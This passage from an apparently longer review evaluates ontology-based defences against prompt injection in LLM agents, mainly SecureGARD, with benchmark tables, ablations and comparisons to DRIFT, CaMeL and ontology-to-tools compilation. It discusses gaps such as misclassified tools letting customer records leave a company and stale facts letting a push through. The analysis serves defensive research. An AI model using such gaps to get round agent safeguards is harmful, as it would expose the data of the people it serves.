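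On the ASB benchmark, SecureGARD used about as many tokens as an undefended agent and fewer than the other defences, so the module probably doesn't query a large model about every call. People may instead have written a table that assigns each benchmark's tools to action classes. If so, the manual work would be much like writing enforcers for KAoS, and a company would have to repeat it for every new tool.

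### Learning axioms from recorded runs

The initial ontology leaves out many effects and dependencies, so before deployment SecureGARD adds axioms based on recorded training runs. It reduces each run to the action class, the verified states before and after, the outcome, and the user task. It discards runs that failed because of a bad plan, a broken tool or an unreliable result, since a better ontology wouldn't have helped.

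Some candidate axioms come from fixed extraction rules, and GPT-4o generates others from summaries of the records. GPT-4o can use only the four relations and the existing classes, so if the ontology has no class for customer records, it can't add one.

In one example, `SendEmailAction` waited in two groups of runs where `VerifiedRecipient` was missing and was ready in two where it was present. The resulting axiom is that the action requires the state. A proposed axiom has to pass several tests:

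- More than one user task must support it, and repeated runs of the same task count only once. For a `requires` axiom, the records must show the action failing without the state and succeeding with it.
- HermiT, a reasoner for OWL, must find no contradiction in the revised ontology.
- A protected set of conclusions must still follow from the ontology.
- The axiom must be compatible with results from a separate set of validation tasks. These can veto an axiom but can't count as support for it.

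If several revisions pass, SecureGARD selects the smallest. It then freezes the TBox, so an attacker's actions after deployment cannot add rules to it.

These tests are sensible, but they suit rules about how tools work better than rules about what a company permits. An agent that tries to attach a file before downloading it will fail, and a system can learn from such failures that attaching requires a download. Sending customer records to a contractor succeeds even if the company forbids it, so the system has no failure to learn from. The email example has the same problem. An ordinary email tool will send to an unverified address, so some existing check must have made the action wait. Xiong and colleagues don't allow the ontology's existing conclusions to count as evidence for the same relation, but they don't explain what held back these emails.

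The training runs, all from AgentDojo, produced 24 new axioms. On ASB, which was not used in training, the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini fell from 4.3% with the initial ontology to 0% with the extended one. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 36.5% to 34.8%. This is the best evidence in the paper that ontology rules improve security and carry over to other tools. The improvement is small compared with the earlier drop from 49.1% with no defence to 4.3% with the initial system. Xiong and colleagues also don't report how many ASB attacks they ran.

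### Comparison with other defences

The other defences in the comparison were a tool filter, Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to plan the expected calls and check any later deviation. It also masks planted instructions in tool results.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. "Tasks" is the share of legitimate tasks completed without attacks, and "attacks" is the attack success rate.

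| | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDojo attacks | ASB tasks | ASB attacks | AgentDyn tasks | AgentDyn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.4% | 27.3% | 51.7% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool filter | 59.5% | 9.0% | – | – | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Progent | 45.3% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| DRIFT | 57.3% | 2.3% | 26.5% | 4.7% | 18.3% | 3.1% |
| CaMeL | 30.3% | 0.7% | – | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
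| SecureGARD | 58.8% | 0.0% | 34.8% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% |

The agent also completed more AgentDojo tasks under attack with SecureGARD (61.6%) than without any defence (37.3%).

The results are less attractive for a model that resists most attacks without a defence. With Qwen3.8-Flash alone, only 2.8% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 2.2% on AgentDyn. SecureGARD reduced both rates to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 87.3% to 61.4% on AgentDojo and from 73.3% to 26.7% on AgentDyn. On ASB, however, the attack success rate fell from 10.5% to zero and the share of tasks completed rose from 23.7% to 35.3%.

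The zeros also warrant some caution. Xiong and colleagues repeated the 477 AgentDojo attacks with four random seeds, and none of the 1,908 runs succeeded, but repeating an attack adds less information than trying a new one. If the 477 attacks were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.6%. They acknowledge that observing no successful attacks isn't an absolute guarantee. The 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks are the benchmark's full set, so they seem to include the tasks that supplied the axioms.

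### How much of the zero comes from the ontology

Xiong and colleagues conclude that SecureGARD's security comes mainly from its explicit rules about actions, because the attack success rate stayed at zero with five models. Their trace of the 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini suggests that the security comes mainly from something else. SecureGARD alters some parts of a tool's result before the agent reads it and leaves the other fields intact.

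| Event | Runs |
|---|---|
| SecureGARD altered at least one tool result | 421 |
| The agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal | 38 |
| SecureGARD rejected or deferred such an action | 13 |
| Such an action ran | 26 |
| The attack succeeded | 0 |

At the 27.3% success rate without a defense, about 130 of the 477 attacks would have succeeded. With the altered results, the agent proposed an action in line with the attacker's goal in only 38 runs. The ontology therefore had no such action to stop in most of the runs where an attack might have succeeded.

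SecureGARD's check on tool calls also let through more of these actions than one would expect. At least one ran in 26 of the 38 runs. The attacker didn't achieve their goal in any of those 26 runs, but the paper doesn't explain why. The actions may have had the wrong arguments or been single steps of longer attacks.

In a separate experiment, Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. Without ontology reasoning about states, the attack success rate rose to 0.21% (one run in 477). Without the axiom that ties actions to the user's goal, it rose to 1.7% (eight runs). They didn't test a variant without the processing of tool results, so they didn't measure its contribution. Li and colleagues' experiments with DRIFT suggest that it could be large. With the same model and benchmark, masking planted instructions alone reduced the attack success rate from 30.67% to 8.96%.

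Testing a defence with one layer removed can understate that layer's value, since the remaining layers may catch the same attacks. The ontology might matter more against an attacker who knows how to get past the processing. Li and colleagues tried such attacks on DRIFT, and the success rate rose only from 1.35% to 2.05%. Xiong and colleagues report no comparable test of SecureGARD.

The ontology's clearest benefit is that more tasks get completed. Removing the shared representation of actions lowered the task completion rate by 34.1 percentage points without attacks and by 29.3 points under attack, presumably because SecureGARD could no longer determine when an action's requirements were met and stopped too many actions. Removing recovery from the waiting state lowered the completion rate by 8.3 and 9.8 points, respectively, and the attack success rate stayed at zero.

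### Why AgentDyn is harder

On AgentDyn, the agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of 60 tasks (46.7%) without a defence and 12 (20.0%) with SecureGARD. It still completed more tasks with SecureGARD than with any other defence, but only one more than with DRIFT.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed the AgentDyn benchmark to expose defences that succeed by holding an agent to its first plan. They found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan in response to what it finds. All of AgentDyn's tasks do, and they take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so a defence that discards every outside instruction will fail.

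SecureGARD permits approved changes of plan, which should help, but Xiong and colleagues don't explain how it approves them. They also don't count its verdicts on AgentDyn. The lost tasks could be due to the execution boundary, to faulty grounding, or to processing that removed helpful instructions along with harmful ones. Attempts to recover from the waiting state also use up some of the 15 rounds of tool calls that each task allows.

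### Generating tools from an ontology

Grounding is unnecessary if the tools come from the ontology. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a chemistry task. The agent reads papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules, and builds a graph of linked facts about how chemists made them.

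A language model reads the ontology and some general instructions, then writes a Python function for each kind of entry. An MCP server offers these functions as tools, and the agent can change the graph only through them. Formal axioms about classes, data types and permitted relations become checks inside the functions. Comments in the ontology, such as advice on naming, become guidance in the prompt and don't override the axioms.

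For example, one paper contains the phrase "heated at 120 C for 12 h". The agent calls the tool for recording a temperature with the value 120 and the unit `C`. The tool rejects the call because the ontology permits only "degree Celsius" and "kelvin", and it returns those two options. The agent retries with "degree Celsius", and the tool creates the entry. Like SecureGARD's waiting verdict, the refusal includes information that lets the agent continue.

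Zhou and colleagues compared the results for 30 papers with 6,705 items that people had annotated by hand. An item counted only if a fixed query could retrieve it from the graph. Precision P, the share of recorded items that matched the annotations, was 0.844. Recall R, the share of annotated items that the agent recorded correctly, was 0.808. The usual combined score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.826

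When the code that returned constraint errors to the agent was disabled, F1 for the steps of a synthesis fell from 0.843 to 0.572, mostly because the agent left more steps incomplete. F1 for the other three kinds of information fell by at most 0.012. The error messages therefore helped mainly with the synthesis steps, which are ordered, structured entries.

The checks can establish that an entry has a valid form but not that it is true. With all the checks on, about one in six of the recorded step items still didn't match the annotations. The evaluation measures the finished graph rather than the generated code, so it doesn't show how often the model translated an axiom into the wrong check. Generating the scripts and prompts cost $5.70, and processing each paper cost about $3.35. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a second ontology or a revision of the first.

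The experiment didn't test security or involve an attacker, but the support company could apply the same method to its policy. It could generate one tool that looks up a customer record and another that sends a record only to an address registered as the company's own. The agent could then share a record with a colleague but would have no tool for sending it outside the company. This works only if the agent has no shell and no other tool that can send data, so the method suits a company's own database better than tools from outside suppliers.

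### What was already there in 2003

The designs have much in common with the older systems. SecureGARD applies a rule to every subclass of an action, as KAoS did, and a reasoner checks changes to the ontology before deployment. Actions in Rei already had preconditions and effects, which correspond closely to `requires`, `establishes` and `invalidates`. SecureGARD's grounding module does the same job as KAoS's enforcers, which Tonti and colleagues considered difficult to write. Xiong and colleagues describe this module in less detail than any other part of SecureGARD.

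SecureGARD adds the waiting verdict, the `observes` relation that helps resolve it, and a procedure for learning axioms. It also comes with measurements of blocked attacks and completed tasks, which Tonti and colleagues didn't have for KAoS or Rei. Ontology-to-tools compilation departs further from the older systems because a model writes the operations to fit the ontology, whereas a KAoS programmer had to fit enforcers to existing operations.

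Unlike KAoS, SecureGARD can't detect conflicts between permissions and bans. Its four relations describe what an action needs and changes, but not whether a company permits it. HermiT can find logical contradictions between axioms, but it has no permissions and bans to compare. SecureGARD's tests therefore wouldn't detect a conflict between the colleague's rule about billing records and the ban on sending customer records outside.

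### The four calls

SecureGARD would probably ground `get_customer` as an action that reads one record. Reading changes nothing, so the axiom about the user's goal doesn't apply, and the lookup runs if its requirements are met. If the tool started forwarding data, SecureGARD would still classify its calls as reads unless somebody updated the grounding.

Whether the export goes through depends on how SecureGARD grounds `ledger_sync`. If SecureGARD grounds it as a transfer of records, and the ontology requires a verified recipient for every transfer, the call waits until the agent can check who owns `hub-2`. The axiom about the user's goal might forbid the export sooner, because the employee asked about only one customer. However, because the export changes nothing in the company's database, SecureGARD could ground it as a read, and the records might then leave the company. Xiong and colleagues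 don't explain what happens to a tool that fits none of the classes.

An administrator could add a state called `Scanned` for the script. Running a script would require this state, a scanner's result would show whether the script is in it, and editing the script would invalidate it. The agent would then have to scan `tidy.py` again after every change before running it. FORGE can enforce a similar order and depends on the scanner in the same way.

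The push suits SecureGARD best because the agent can look up the missing facts. The administrator could require the repository to be private, and the call would wait until the agent had confirmed this with the hosting service. This rule is stricter than the policy because it also blocks harmless pushes to public repositories. Either a private repository or the absence of customer records should be enough, but the four relations alone don't express such alternatives. The confirmation can also go out of date. The ABox drops a fact only when one of the agent's own actions invalidates or replaces it, so if a colleague makes the repository public between the query and the push, the push still goes through.
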